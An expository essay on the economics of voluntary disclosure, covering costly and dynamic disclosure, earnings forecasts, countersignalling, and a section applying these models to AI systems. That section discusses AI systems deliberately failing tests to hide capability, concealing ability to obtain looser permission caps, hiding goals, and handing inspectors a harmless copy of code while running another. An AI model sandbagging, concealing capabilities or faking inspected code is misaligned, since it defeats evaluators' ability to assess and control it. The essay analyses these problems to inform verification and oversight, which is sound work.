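where $\tilde{x}$ is the type. If the cost is the same for everyone, this is the cost model. In the 0-to-1 example it reads $P = (P + c)/2$, and the answer is $c$ again. If the cost is zero with probability $p$ and infinite otherwise, it is Dye's model, since having no evidence amounts to being unable to disclose at any price.

Suppose half the senders can disclose for free and the other half would have to pay 0.4, and receivers can't tell which is which. The silence belief is then 0.283. Senders with free proof disclose above 0.283, and the others only above 0.683. So a sender of type 0.3 may disclose while one of type 0.65 stays silent, and both can be acting rationally. Overall, 48% of senders are silent. If everyone instead had to pay the average cost of 0.2, the silence belief would be 0.2 and 40% would be silent. Bertomeu and colleagues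 prove that more uncertainty about costs reduces disclosure in a version where costs follow a bell-shaped distribution, as long as the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is already large.

Receivers can sometimes hold more than one self-consistent belief about silent firms. In one example, the population has a weak cluster of firms and a strong one, and every firm faces a disclosure cost of 3. Receivers can value a silent firm at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, depending on which firms they expect to stay silent. If they expect only weak firms to be silent, strong firms disclose to avoid being taken for weak ones, and the expectation comes true. If they expect silence from both clusters, they value silent firms highly enough that many strong firms stay silent. An observer who knew the costs and the range of quality still couldn't tell which of these cases she was looking at.

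### Does a positive cost always stop full disclosure?

Kartik and colleagues write that a disclosure cost is well known to rule out full disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues call this common statement incorrect. Their condition for a full-disclosure equilibrium is that every sender's type, minus his disclosure cost, is at least the lowest type. The worst receivers can believe about a silent sender is that he is the lowest type, so that belief must be enough to deter silence.

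The usual statement is right in the 0-to-1 example, because a fixed cost fails the condition there. With a cost of 0.1, a sender of type 0.05 would get $-0.05$ by disclosing and at least 0 by staying silent.

Disclosure costs may silence almost nobody if low types have low costs. Suppose types are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosing costs each sender 40% of his type, so type 0.8 loses 0.32 and type 0.1 loses 0.04. If receivers estimate a silent sender's type at 0.5, all types below 0.83 stay silent, because they would keep less than 0.5 after disclosing. The average type in that group is 0.42, so receivers lower their estimate to 0.42. The silent group then shrinks and its average falls again, until the estimate reaches 0. Everybody but the lowest type discloses, at an average cost of 0.2. If every sender faced that same cost of 0.2, 40% would stay silent. If disclosing instead costs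 each sender more than half his type, total silence is also an equilibrium. The algebra is the same as in Akerlof's used car market, where keeping the car corresponds to disclosing and the price of an anonymous car corresponds to receivers' estimate of a silent sender.

Bertomeu and colleagues describe a stranger route to full disclosure, which works even with a fixed cost if senders can also spend money publicly without proving anything. With a cost of 0.3, types above 0.3 pay it and prove their type. For a sender of type 0.2, proof costs more than it is worth, so he visibly wastes 0.2, and receivers conclude that his type is 0.2. He is left with nothing, but he can't do better by wasting more or less, because receivers always take his type to be the amount he wasted. Every type is revealed, but no sender gains compared with the ordinary equilibrium, and all those below 0.6 lose. Bertomeu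 and colleagues themselves doubt that managers would settle on this. Elsewhere in the paper they propose that, when there are several equilibria, we should expect the one with the highest silence belief, because senders who prefer it could say how they want their silence understood and be believed. By that test, full disclosure is expected only when it is the only equilibrium.

Their last exception involves a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very low types are fairly common. Types follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at 0 and falls away exponentially on both sides without ever reaching zero. Below any negative threshold, the average type is 1 lower than the threshold. If disclosure costs less than 1, the best silent sender gains by disclosing wherever the threshold is, so no equilibrium with partial silence exists.

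This seems to depend on there being no worst type. When the scale has no bottom, full disclosure would require receivers to rank a silent sender below every number, and Hummel and colleagues show that it fails under any ordinary belief about silence. Cutting the distribution off at $-10$ and setting the cost at 0.5 restores an equilibrium with silence, but only types within about 1.3 of the bottom stay silent, which is fewer than one sender in ten thousand. So where hidden disasters are possible and bad enough, a moderate cost still does little to justify silence.

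### What earnings forecasts show

Firms often disclose news below the threshold, which no firm should do under a fixed cost or Dye's kind of uncertainty. Bertomeu and colleagues use 19,060 firm-years of data on whether managers issued a forecast of the next year's earnings per share. The average forecast is 0.21 standard deviations above the analysts' consensus, so managers lean towards good news, but the forecasts spread widely on both sides of the consensus.

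A researcher can't see what a silent manager knew, so the paper relates the decision to forecast to the firm's eventual earnings. The fitted equation implies that a manager issues a forecast about 30% of the time when earnings turn out one standard deviation below the consensus, 34% when they match it, and 38% when they are one standard deviation above. The silence belief is $-0.11$, so an investor who hears nothing should lower her expectation only slightly, by about a ninth of a standard deviation.

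In the same units, the estimated cost of disclosing has a mean of 1.77 and a standard deviation of 4.04. These figures are hard to interpret as expenses. The mean is nearly three times the standard deviation of what managers know about coming earnings (0.65), and the spread implies that about a third of the costs are negative, meaning that the firm would want to forecast even if its share price didn't benefit. The definition of cost is broad, though, and includes litigation risk and the state of having no information. The estimate is probably best understood as a measure of how much of the decision to forecast is unrelated to the news, for instance because some firms always issue forecasts and others never do.

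The estimates are also a weaker test of the theory than they seem, because the model has as many unknowns as equations and can fit these data whether or not it is true. It assumes that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news, and when the authors drop this assumption, the data no longer determine the size of the cost. They also argue that the low rate of forecasting when earnings match the consensus is evidence against Dye's model, but that model would produce the same low rate if most managers had no forecast to give. The bad-news forecasts are much better evidence, because neither classic model allows them and varying costs explain them easily.

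### Silence over time

So far the sender has had one chance to speak. If evidence can arrive at any time, what silence means depends on how long it has lasted.

Suppose the type never changes, and each month half of the senders who still have no evidence receive it. The chance $q$ that a sender has no evidence is then a half after one month and a quarter after two. By the formula above, the silence belief starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.414 after one month, 0.333 after two, 0.111 after six and 0.015 after a year. A sender of type 0.3 who gets his evidence early withholds it until the third month, when the silence belief falls below 0.3. Jiang likewise predicts that firms become more willing to disclose bad news as the earnings announcement approaches, because the market grows surer that the manager knows the figures. But if a tenth of senders will never have any evidence, the silence belief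 stops falling at 0.240, and a receiver whose belief falls further is too suspicious.

Outside news can also lead a sender to disclose a result he had withheld. Say that $p$ is 0.5 and a sender of type 0.3 stays silent, which gives him an estimate of 0.414. Then a newspaper reveals that his type is no higher than 0.6. The estimate for silence falls proportionally to 0.249, and he now gains by proving that he is a 0.3. Jung and Kwon suggested that investors can detect withholding in this way. A manager who responds to bad outside news by showing that things are less bad than feared has probably had the information for some time. Another sender's disclosure can have the same effect as outside news.

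The models so far take the sender's type as fixed, but it can change. A kitchen that earned an A two years ago may be filthy now, and a developer may have updated an AI model since its last safety test. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, study a state that switches at random between good and bad. At some unknown date the sender receives one piece of hard evidence about the state at that moment, and he may disclose it then, later or never. He wants the receiver to believe at every moment that the current state is good. The paper compares evidence that carries a date with evidence that doesn't.

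If it does, the sender discloses good evidence immediately, because waiting can't make it look fresher and others think less of him while he stays silent. He holds bad evidence until it is stale. An old bad result is weak evidence about the present, because the kitchen may have recovered since, and eventually proving that the result is old makes a better impression than staying silent. He discloses at exactly that point, however patient he is. If bad kitchens never recover, he never discloses bad evidence.

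As in Dye's model, the silence belief under dated evidence is the lowest that any disclosure rule could justify. But it doesn't fall towards zero, because the receiver suspects the sender only of hiding a recent bad result. If time is measured in years, Kolb and Zhou's example has a state that switches about once a year and evidence that takes two years to arrive on average. Starting from even odds, the silence belief falls to about 0.45 and stays there, and a sender withholds bad evidence for about fourteen months.

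If results are undated, the sender can pass off an old good result as a new one. Suppose customers expect owners to post an A as soon as they get it. If an owner waits a week before posting his, it will always look a week newer than it is, but during that week customers will think he is no better than average. If the prior is high, he loses little by this, so he waits.

But every sender in his position reasons the same way, so receivers come to expect that senders are holding back good results. Kolb and Zhou study the case where a bad state is permanent and find that, if the prior is high enough, the equilibrium has three phases. At first nobody discloses anything, and the receiver learns nothing about the sender from silence. Then senders release their good evidence gradually and at random. After that they disclose good evidence as soon as they get it, and silence is bad news in the usual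 way. The release has to be gradual because, if everyone disclosed at the same time, a sender could wait a moment longer and have his evidence taken for new. When good states go bad at the same rate at which the sender discounts the future, all three phases occur if the prior is above 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75 the gradual release begins immediately, and at 0.5 or below senders never delay.

Undated bad evidence can stay hidden for much longer than dated bad evidence, since the sender can't prove that it is old. When senders are impatient and the bad state can recover, Kolb and Zhou find an equilibrium in which senders disclose undated bad evidence in isolated bursts, with long gaps that let the hidden results age together. The model has other equilibria, and the three phases are unique only among equilibria of that general shape. In every equilibrium, though, if the prior is high enough,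 some senders hold back good evidence at the start, and by some finite date none of them is still holding any.

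## What an AI can prove about itself

A sender can have plenty of evidence that he can disclose at no cost and still be unable to distinguish himself from worse types, because they can show the same evidence. AI systems often have this problem. Here the sender is the system itself, which affects what others learn through its performance and, in more speculative cases, by choosing who can inspect its code.

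### Evidence that an imitator can't produce

*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) shows what evidence full disclosure requires. The answer depends on which types would gain from being mistaken for which others. A C owner would like customers to take him for a B, and a B owner would like them to take him for an A. In any group of types, the worst case is a member whom nobody else in the group wants to be mistaken for. Full disclosure requires each type to have a message that narrows the possibilities to a group in which he is the worst case. So a B owner needs a document that no C owner could get. It doesn't matter if an A owner could get it too, since no A owner wants to pass for a B.

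The proof therefore only has to rule out types that would want to imitate the sender. In one of the paper's examples, type 1 would like to be taken for type 2, and type 2 for type 3, but type 1 doesn't want to be taken for type 3. If type 3 can prove that he is "1 or 3", that is enough, because type 1 could send the same message but doesn't want to. If the most he can prove is "2 or 3", type 2 will send that message too, even if he could prove that he is a 2, and full disclosure fails.

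This condition is both necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium with full disclosure to exist, as long as the wish to imitate doesn't run in a circle. It did with the weak and strong armies, since each wanted to pass for the other.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation*, express the same idea as a test for allocating public housing and other scarce goods by need. The authority wants to accept a set of documents that every true claimant can supply and nobody else can. It can do so exactly when every true claimant has some document that no outsider could submit. If one outsider can reproduce everything a true claimant could show, no test will work, however much evidence the claimant brings.

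Whether the reassuring type of AI system has a proof that the alarming type can't produce depends on what the system is trying to prove.

### "I can do this task"

A system can prove that it is able to do a task by doing it. If a test has ten questions with four possible answers each, a system that guesses will get them all right about once in a million attempts. A perfect score is therefore close to proof, provided the system had no help and hadn't seen the answers before.

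Suppose AI systems have five equally common levels of ability, and each system can demonstrate any level up to its own. If every system wants receivers to think it is capable, disclosure unravels as it did for the five types of restaurant, and receivers conclude that a system is at level 1 if it demonstrates nothing.

### "I cannot do this task"

Sometimes the receiver worries about what a system can do. A regulator might restrict any system that can break into computer networks, which makes the reassuring type a system that can't. But such a system can't prove its inability by trying the task and failing, because a capable system can fail on purpose.

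Suppose that systems at the same five levels now all want a low estimate. Each can present the record of a level 1 system, so they all do, and the receiver's estimate stays at 3. A system that really is at level 1 cannot show anything that would lower the estimate.

A failed test is informative only to the extent that capable systems don't hold back. If a share $p$ of systems can do the task, a share $h$ of those hold back, and the others succeed, then

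$$P(\text{can do it} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{ph}{ph + (1 - p)}.$$

If $p = 1/2$ and $h = 1/5$, a failure lowers the probability that the system is capable from 50% to 17%. If every capable system holds back, the probability stays at 50%. The receiver can't determine $h$ from the test results alone.

Better evidence of inability has to come from something the system doesn't control, but a receiver may not need that evidence. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, separates an agent's capability (what it can do) from its authorization (what others permit it to do). A company might be able to prove that its system has no network connection. This wouldn't show that the system is unable to break into networks, but it would make that question less urgent.

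### "I have no hidden goal"

This claim is harder to prove because it is about an absence. Similarly, a document can prove that one of Huang and Lee's housing applicants is disabled without proving that she has no disqualifying record as a tenant. Even telling applicants to submit all their evidence doesn't help if the authority can't tell whether they have complied.

An applicant can still prove a clean history if someone keeps a register in which any bad record would appear and will certify that her name isn't in it. For a short program, the code can serve as the register, since a reader may be able to check every instruction. Nobody yet knows how to certify a large trained model in this way. Good behaviour doesn't prove that a model has no hidden goal, because a model with one could behave well for as long as that served the goal.

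If no clearance exists, even a harmless system can't show one, so its failure to do so is no evidence against it. The receiver may still decide to be careful. In Huang and Lee's conservative rule, the authority gives each document the lowest priority of anyone who could have submitted it. An applicant without a clearance gets no points for a clean history, though she may well have one. Similarly, a company could reasonably keep a system away from its payroll because the system can't prove that it is harmless. The company can do this to limit its risk without concluding that the system is probably harmful.

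Huang and Lee also show that being able to prove each of two conditions doesn't always make it possible to prove that both hold. Suppose the authority accepts either proof of disability or proof of a clean record, but can't read the two together. It can't identify the applicants who are disabled and have a clean record, because people who meet only one condition can also provide one of the proofs. A claim that an AI system is "capable and harmless" has a similar weakness if one version of the system passed the capability tests and another passed the safety tests.

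"I have shown you everything" is also a claim of absence, because it means that nothing was withheld. Milgrom assumed that buyers could verify this claim. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) says a common theme in later work is that unraveling fails without such proof.

### A system that doesn't know its own goals

The disclosure models assume that a sender understands what its evidence proves, but a trained AI may be unable to identify its own goals. If so, its statement that it has no hidden goal would tell us little even if we knew the AI was honest, because its belief might be wrong.

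Its silence would also tell us little, as Dye's model of a sender who may have no evidence illustrates. Suppose harmlessness is measured from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and only one system in ten can identify its goals and prove what they are. In the model, silent systems then have an average harmlessness of 0.487, compared with 0.5 for all systems. About 95% of systems are silent, and only about one in twenty of those is hiding anything.

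A system might also behave as though it were concealing a goal without knowing that it had one. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that selection can have this effect. If developers retrain or remove systems whose misconduct they detect, the remaining systems will include those whose misconduct they missed, even if no system understands the situation. A theory of incentives may still describe the behaviour, but it would be a mistake to treat such a system's silence as a decision to keep a secret.

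### When concealing ability pays

Bergemann and fellow economists ask what a designer should do with an AI agent when she knows neither what it wants nor what it can do. They are cautious about the word "preferences", which on one of their readings is just shorthand for coherent behaviour. Their central assumption is that an agent can hide its capabilities but can't fake ones it lacks, because a more capable agent can pass every test that a less capable one can, but not the other way round.

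The designer in this model commits in advance to how she will treat each test result, unlike the receivers in the unraveling argument. This makes disclosure easier to obtain, because she can promise not to use a good result against the system that produced it.

One of their examples concerns permissions. The right action is a number $\theta$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, such as the amount to spend on a repair. The system observes $\theta$ and the designer doesn't. She wants the action to equal $\theta$ and loses the square of any difference. The system would rather choose $\theta + b$, where $b$ is its bias. Its capability $c$ is the highest action it can take, and the designer can also impose a cap $\bar{a}$, so the system ends up choosing

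$$\min\{\theta + b,\; c,\; \bar{a}\}.$$

If she knows the bias and the system is capable enough to reach the cap, her best cap is $1 - b$. The cap only has an effect when $\theta$ is above $\bar{a} - b$, and she wants it to equal the average $\theta$ in those cases, which is halfway between $\bar{a} - b$ and 1. Solving for $\bar{a}$ gives $1 - b$. For a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 0.7.

She doesn't know the bias, but she knows how it varies with capability. She can set the cap according to the capability a system demonstrates. The system will demonstrate everything it can do as long as the cap never falls when demonstrated capability rises, because it never loses from a higher cap. If the cap falls at some point, systems above that point will conceal some of their capability to get the higher cap.

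In one of the paper's illustrations, more capable systems are less biased, with $b = 0.5 - 0.4c$. If capabilities run from 0.5 to 1, the least capable system has a bias of 0.3 and the most capable has a bias of 0.1. With full knowledge, the designer would set a cap of 0.5 for the least capable system, which is as high as it can go anyway, and 0.9 for the most capable. Her ideal cap rises with capability across the whole range, so no system gains by concealing anything, and she does as well with evaluation as she would with full knowledge.

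Now suppose that more capable systems are more biased, with $b = 0.4c - 0.1$. Her ideal cap rises with capability until both are about 0.79, then falls to 0.7 for the most capable system. She can't implement the falling part, because every system with a capability above 0.79 would present itself as a 0.79. The best she can do is set one cap for everyone, so asking systems to demonstrate their capabilities doesn't help her. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, that cap is about 0.75.

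"Futile" may overstate the loss in this example. For the most capable system, her average squared error is 0.072 with no cap, 0.0547 with the common cap, and 0.0540 with full knowledge. The common cap gives her nearly all of the benefit, and she can impose it without the system's cooperation.

Both results follow from the condition on evidence. If more capable systems are less biased, the reassuring type can do something that the alarming type can't. If more capable systems are more biased, the reassuring type is the weaker system, and the stronger system can imitate it. Bias can also peak at a middling level of capability. The best policy then sets a common cap for systems in the middle and relaxes it for those that prove they are capable enough to be past the peak.

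The tests in this example measure capability, not bias. The good result therefore depends on the designer already knowing how the two are related, which lets her take a high score as evidence of low bias. If she wrongly believed that capable systems were less biased, she would give the loosest caps to the systems that should have the tightest. In another of the paper's examples, all systems are equally capable and differ only in bias. Every system can then submit every report, so a report of low bias is cheap talk.

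With several agents, the designer can also ask them about each other. Bergemann and colleagues find that if agents with different characteristics hold different beliefs about the other agents, she can score their reports against one another and obtain any outcome she wants. This requires unlimited rewards that cost her nothing, and they present it as a benchmark. Coordinated reports would also be a problem, since the paper shows only that honest reporting is one possible equilibrium.

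### Unraveling among advanced agents

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers much more advanced systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. He asks why two such systems might end up in a conflict that leaves both worse off than some available settlement. One reason is private information. If one side doesn't know how strong the other is, it may gamble on a demand that a strong opponent will reject.

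Unraveling could prevent fights, because strong agents would prove their strength so that weaker opponents give in. AGIs might be unusually good at proving this, since they could copy themselves and let others inspect the copies.

In Clifton's example of how unraveling can fail, an agent has military strength $\theta$, which determines its chance $p(\theta)$ of winning a war, and information $v$ about a secret military technology. If the agent can prove $\theta$ without revealing $v$, unraveling occurs. But if an inspection would reveal both, a strong agent may prefer to stay silent. The loss from revealing $v$ is then a disclosure cost.

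DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, work through a similar case. Country 1 offers to split a territory with country 2. Country 2 is either weak or strong, and it has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors would learn both how strong country 2 is and where its weak point is, and country 1 could then attack that point.

Suppose, for example, that country 2 would win a war with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.6 if strong, that the territory is worth 1, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A weak country 2 will accept any share of at least 0.2, and a strong one will accept any share of at least 0.5. If country 1 thinks the chance that its opponent is strong is below 60%, it does best to offer 0.2 and risk a war. A strong country 2 then fights and gets 0.5 on average, while country 1 gets 0.3 and the remaining 0.2 is lost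 to the war.

If a strong country 2 let inspectors in, country 1 would raise its offer to 0.5. Country 2 stays silent because that is no more than it expects from fighting, and it would then also suffer an attack on its weak point. In this game even a tiny loss from disclosure would keep it silent, because country 1 makes the only offer and never offers more than it has to. With no weak point, a strong country 2 would be indifferent between proving its strength and fighting, so unraveling would depend on which it chose. An agent with more bargaining power would have a stronger reason to disclose.

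Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might fail to disclose private information even though they are good at disclosing it. First, while several AGIs are developing quickly, an agent that takes time to make itself or its successor more transparent may fall behind. Second, early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. Third, an agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that the only way to learn it is to run computationally demanding simulations of what the agent would do, and it may be hard to check that what the agent disclosed is its actual private information.

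As systems mature, they might overcome the problems of pressure and missing abilities, but they would still face a computational limit. Clifton warns that small improvements in agents' ability to disclose and to make commitments could even make conflict worse. For instance, an agent whose threats are more credible may be bolder about making them.

### Is the inspected copy the real one?

An agent could hand over a copy of harmless code and run something else. This is a serious objection to any scheme in which agents inspect each other, because the claim "This is the code that governs my behaviour" is useful only if an agent that runs different code can't produce the same evidence. A file alone doesn't meet that standard, because anyone can write a file.

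Access to the machine producing the agent's messages would be better evidence. But the agent may have other copies elsewhere, including some that are currently offline, and "there are no other copies of me" is another claim of absence. A third party that hosts the agent and records what has run could vouch for the code, but both sides would have to trust that third party. Inspection by simulation has a further weakness, because a copy that recognizes it is in a simulation might not act as the original would.

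A more capable agent may be better at proving that a copy is genuine, but it may also be better at faking one, and nobody knows which ability will grow faster. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) acknowledge in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that this problem is an obstacle to putting their proposal into practice.

### Disclosure on conditions

In the example, a strong country 2 can't prove its strength without exposing its weak point to attack. It might still agree to an inspection through conditional disclosure, which takes effect only if the other party is bound to a stated agreement. Suppose country 2 admits inspectors only if country 1 is committed to leaving the weak point alone and to offering a share equal to country 2's chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 0.6 without a war and country 1 gets 0.4, so each is 0.1 better off than if they had fought.

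DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem generalizes this. Each player submits a commitment device, a rule that decides what to do and whom to tell based on the devices that the others submit. In the equilibrium they construct, every player's device works as follows:

- If all the other players have submitted the agreed devices, it discloses the player's type to them and carries out the player's part of an agreed plan.
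- If one player has submitted anything else, it tells that player nothing, shares the type with the remaining players, and joins them in a punishment.

The plan has to satisfy two conditions. It must be feasible, and each player must expect to do at least as well under it as he could do against the punishment, whatever his type. If $x_j(t_j)$ is what player $j$ expects from the plan when his type is $t_j$, the second condition is

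$$x_j(t_j) \;\ge\; \max_{a_j} \, E\big[u_j(t, a_j, \tau_{-j}) \mid t_j\big],$$

where $\tau_{-j}$ is the punishment and $a_j$ is his best response to it. The punished player doesn't know the others' types, which is why the devices must keep them from him.

Under the theorem, every plan that meets these conditions is an equilibrium outcome. This includes the efficient ones, where no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. In earlier work without verifiable disclosure, a plan also had to give players no reason to lie about their types. That requirement would rule out the agreement between the two countries, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.6 instead of the 0.3 it was due. The theorem doesn't need the requirement because the plan depends on types that have been proven.

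Conditional disclosure can help even when nobody has a weak point to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton take an example from research on contests in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation, and a firm that values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32 and makes an expected profit of 0.32. If both firms were bound to disclose their valuations and to let the one with the higher valuation win with a tiny bid, the expected profit of a firm that values the prize at 0.8 would be almost 0.64.

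The devices in the theorem cooperate only with the exact devices in the agreed set, so two agents with equivalent but differently written rules would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a computer program that cooperates with any program that would cooperate with it. It finds out by simulating the other program, which may in turn be simulating it. To stop this from going on forever, the programs cooperate without checking with a small probability $\epsilon$, using a shared random signal so that they do it at the same time. A player can exploit this slightly, but gains at most

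$$\delta = \bar{u}\left((1 - \epsilon)^{-2} - 1\right),$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the highest payoff anyone could get. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, that is about 2% of the highest payoff.

Showing someone your program might also show them the secrets stored in it. One suggestion in the 2023 paper is a secure box in which copies of the agents read each other's code and report only what the agreement allows. If a copy tries to send anything else, the box deletes its contents. This protects the secrets, but it doesn't prove that the copies are genuine. Researchers have since tried a related idea with language models in secure enclaves.

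### An agent that refuses even a conditional offer

Clifton argues from the theorem that agents able to disclose conditionally always have an efficient equilibrium available. So if silence would lead to conflict and agents still don't disclose conditionally, it must be because they can't. On this view, a refusal is evidence of a technical obstacle, not of the agent's strength or weakness.

But the theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists, not that agents will choose it. Clifton's own list of the causes of conflict includes failures to coordinate on an efficient outcome.

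In the example of the two countries, suppose the chance that country 2 is strong is 30%. Without disclosure, country 1 expects 0.65, because its low offer usually succeeds. Under the agreement described above it expects 0.61, so it would rather not sign. Another efficient agreement gives country 2 only what it could get by fighting, and under it country 1 expects 0.71. Each side will prefer a different agreement, so talks could break down over the terms even though both have the technology. It would be odd to blame country 2 for staying silent if country 1 was the one that refused to be bound.

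An agent may also refuse because it benefits from the other side's uncertainty. If country 1 thinks the chance of a strong opponent is 70%, it offers 0.5 to be safe, and country 2 gets that much even if it is weak. A weak country 2 would get only 0.3 under the agreement, so it has good reason to turn inspectors away, whatever they promise. This case doesn't lead to war, so it isn't a counterexample to Clifton's claim, but it is the case a suspicious receiver has in mind.

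A credible conditional offer removes one innocent explanation for silence, the fear of how the other side would use the information. Suppose half of all agents are dangerous, and every dangerous agent refuses inspection. If half of the harmless agents also refuse because inspection would expose a weakness, a refusal raises the chance that an agent is dangerous from 50% to 67%. If a conditional offer reassures all but a tenth of the harmless agents, and only that tenth still refuses, a refusal raises the chance to 91%.

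These figures hold only if the harmless agents can accept the offer and believe that the other side is bound by it. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that no present human institution or AI system is as transparent, or as able to commit itself, as their theorem assumes. They add that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so systems from different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. For a model in use today, the developer would also have to make or accept the offer.

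## Good reasons for silence that receivers cannot see

A conditional offer does not help a sender who has good news, can prove it at little or no cost, and stays silent for a reason other than fear of how the receiver will use it. Economists have modelled several such reasons, and in some of these models silence is a good sign.

### An audience with unknown tastes

Suppose a firm is about to sell securities and can prove how risky its business is, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of investors like risk and would pay $x$ for the securities of a firm with risk level $x$. The other half dislike risk and would pay $6 - x$. The firm doesn't know which kind of investor it will meet. Bond and Zeng (2022) study firms in this position in *Silence is safest*.

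Suppose type 5 is twice as common as each of the other types, and only type 3 discloses. The silent types then average 3.4, so a silent firm gets 3.4 from an investor who likes risk and 2.6 from one who doesn't. If a type 5 disclosed, it would get 5 from the first investor and 1 from the second. Its average price is 3 whether it discloses or not, but silence narrows the range. A firm that dislikes uncertainty about its price therefore stays silent if it is a 1, 2, 4 or 5. Type 3 discloses because that gets it 3 for certain.

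*Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that an unknown audience isn't enough to produce this result. Suppose 60% of investors like risk. A firm of type $x$ that discloses then expects a price of $2.4 + 0.2x$, which rises with $x$. If firms care only about the average price, they all want to look risky, and the usual unraveling starts with type 5. Firms stay silent only if they are sufficiently averse to risk. Risk aversion among investors instead encourages disclosure, because they pay less for a firm they know less about.

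An investor who likes risk should raise her estimate of a silent firm slightly, from 3.33 to 3.4. For an investor who dislikes risk, the same change is slightly bad news. Neither can accuse the firm of hiding something from her unless she knows which kind of investor it expected to meet. Bond and Zeng give the example of a politician's old tax returns. Some voters want to see a high income, as proof of success, and others a low one, which would excuse the low taxes he is known to have paid. A voter who assumes that everyone shares her preference will misread his silence.

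Bond and Zeng cite a finding that the top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings, while mid-ranked schools are the most likely. This fits their prediction that extreme types stay silent, but a simpler explanation for the top schools is that applicants already know how good they are.

### Modesty

In *Too cool for school?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) call this kind of silence countersignalling. In their example, a job applicant decides whether to mention his school grades, knowing that the interviewer will also hear from his former boss. His productivity is low (400), medium (700) or high (900), and low and high applicants are equally common. Medium and high applicants both have good grades. The boss gives a good reference to 75% of high applicants, 50% of medium ones and 25% of low ones. In the original example, a low applicant could lie about his grades at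 some risk, but suppose here that anyone who mentions his grades has to show a transcript.

If the interviewer expects only medium applicants to show their grades, she values anyone who does at 700. A silent applicant with a good reference is three times as likely to be high as low, so she values him at 775. With a bad reference, she values him at 525. Before the reference arrives, the applicants can expect the following:

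| Applicant | Shows grades | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Low (400) | not possible | 587.5 |
| Medium (700) | 700 | 650 |
| High (900) | 700 | 712.5 |

The high applicant stays silent because he trusts the reference to separate him from the low applicants. Showing his grades would group him with the medium ones. A medium applicant shows his grades because he can't risk being mistaken for a low one. If the reference were wrong about high and low applicants more than about 28% of the time, high applicants would do better to show their grades too.

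Higher disclosure costs can increase disclosure here, unlike in models where cost is the only obstacle. If good grades cost a medium applicant more than 50 to earn, he stops earning them. High applicants can then no longer stand out from him by staying silent, so they have to show their grades.

High applicants don't necessarily benefit from being modest. If the three types are equally common, there is also an equilibrium in which the interviewer expects everyone with good grades to show them, and a high applicant can expect about 807. He stays silent in the other equilibrium only because the interviewer would take him for a medium applicant if he showed his grades.

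Harbaugh and To later showed that modesty can arise even when disclosure is free and the receiver has only weak information of her own. In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a free certificate proves that the sender's quality is at least 0.4. The receiver also gets a private hint, which is favourable with a probability equal to the sender's quality. If nobody shows a certificate, she estimates quality at 2/3 after a favourable hint and 1/3 after an unfavourable one, so a sender of quality $q$ expects

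$$\tfrac{2}{3}q + \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - q) = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{q}{3}.$$

Suppose the receiver would assume that anyone who showed a certificate had quality 0.4, the lowest a certificate holder can have. A sender of quality 0.4 expects 0.467 from silence, and better senders expect more, so nobody shows a certificate.

She has reason to suspect the weakest holder, because he can expect the least from her hint and so has the most to gain from showing his certificate. If she had no hint, every holder would gain equally, and she would have no reason to single out the weakest. She would then value a certificate at the holders' average of 0.7, so they would all show it.

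Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this example, and the outcome depends on who discloses at first. If only holders below 0.7 show their certificates, receivers think less of a certificate, and holders above 0.64 do better by hiding theirs. The cutoff then falls to 0.56, then 0.44, and so on until nobody shows one. If holders up to somewhat above 0.8 show theirs at first, everyone ends up doing so. Silence about the certificate cannot last if the standard is above 0.5, if people expect little of the sender from the start, or if there are enough separate grades. A sender may also welcome a law requiring disclosure, because it lets him reveal good news without seeming anxious to.

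Harbaugh and To checked how economics faculty with PhDs in one US state used titles such as "Dr" and "Professor". In their voicemail greetings, 5% of those at universities with doctoral programmes used one, compared with 27% at other universities. On course syllabi, the figures were 1% and 41%. The data fit the theory, but local custom could produce the same gap. Still, nobody would infer from a missing title that a professor at a well-known department has no doctorate, because the department's reputation already implies one. To interpret modest silence, a receiver needs to know what the sender expected her to have learned elsewhere.

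### A public test

In the job example, the reference was there from the start. Quigley and Walther (2017), in *Inside and outside information*, study how disclosure changes when outside information improves. A bank knows what its assets are worth and can prove it at a small cost. Investors will withdraw their money unless they think the assets are worth at least $p$, and without further news they would withdraw. After the bank decides whether to disclose, a regulator publishes a stress test, which is a noisy estimate of how well the bank would survive a crisis.

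If there is no test, every bank worth at least $p$ discloses and silence marks a bank as bad. A test changes this if some results are too good for any bad bank to get. Let $\hat{s}$ be the best result that a bad bank could get. The best bank prefers silence, even if investors expect all the other good banks to disclose, when

$$H(\hat{s} \mid \bar{\theta}) < c,$$

where $H(\hat{s} \mid \bar{\theta})$ is the chance that the best bank scores no higher than $\hat{s}$, and $c$ is the cost of disclosure as a fraction of what the bank gains by keeping its investors.

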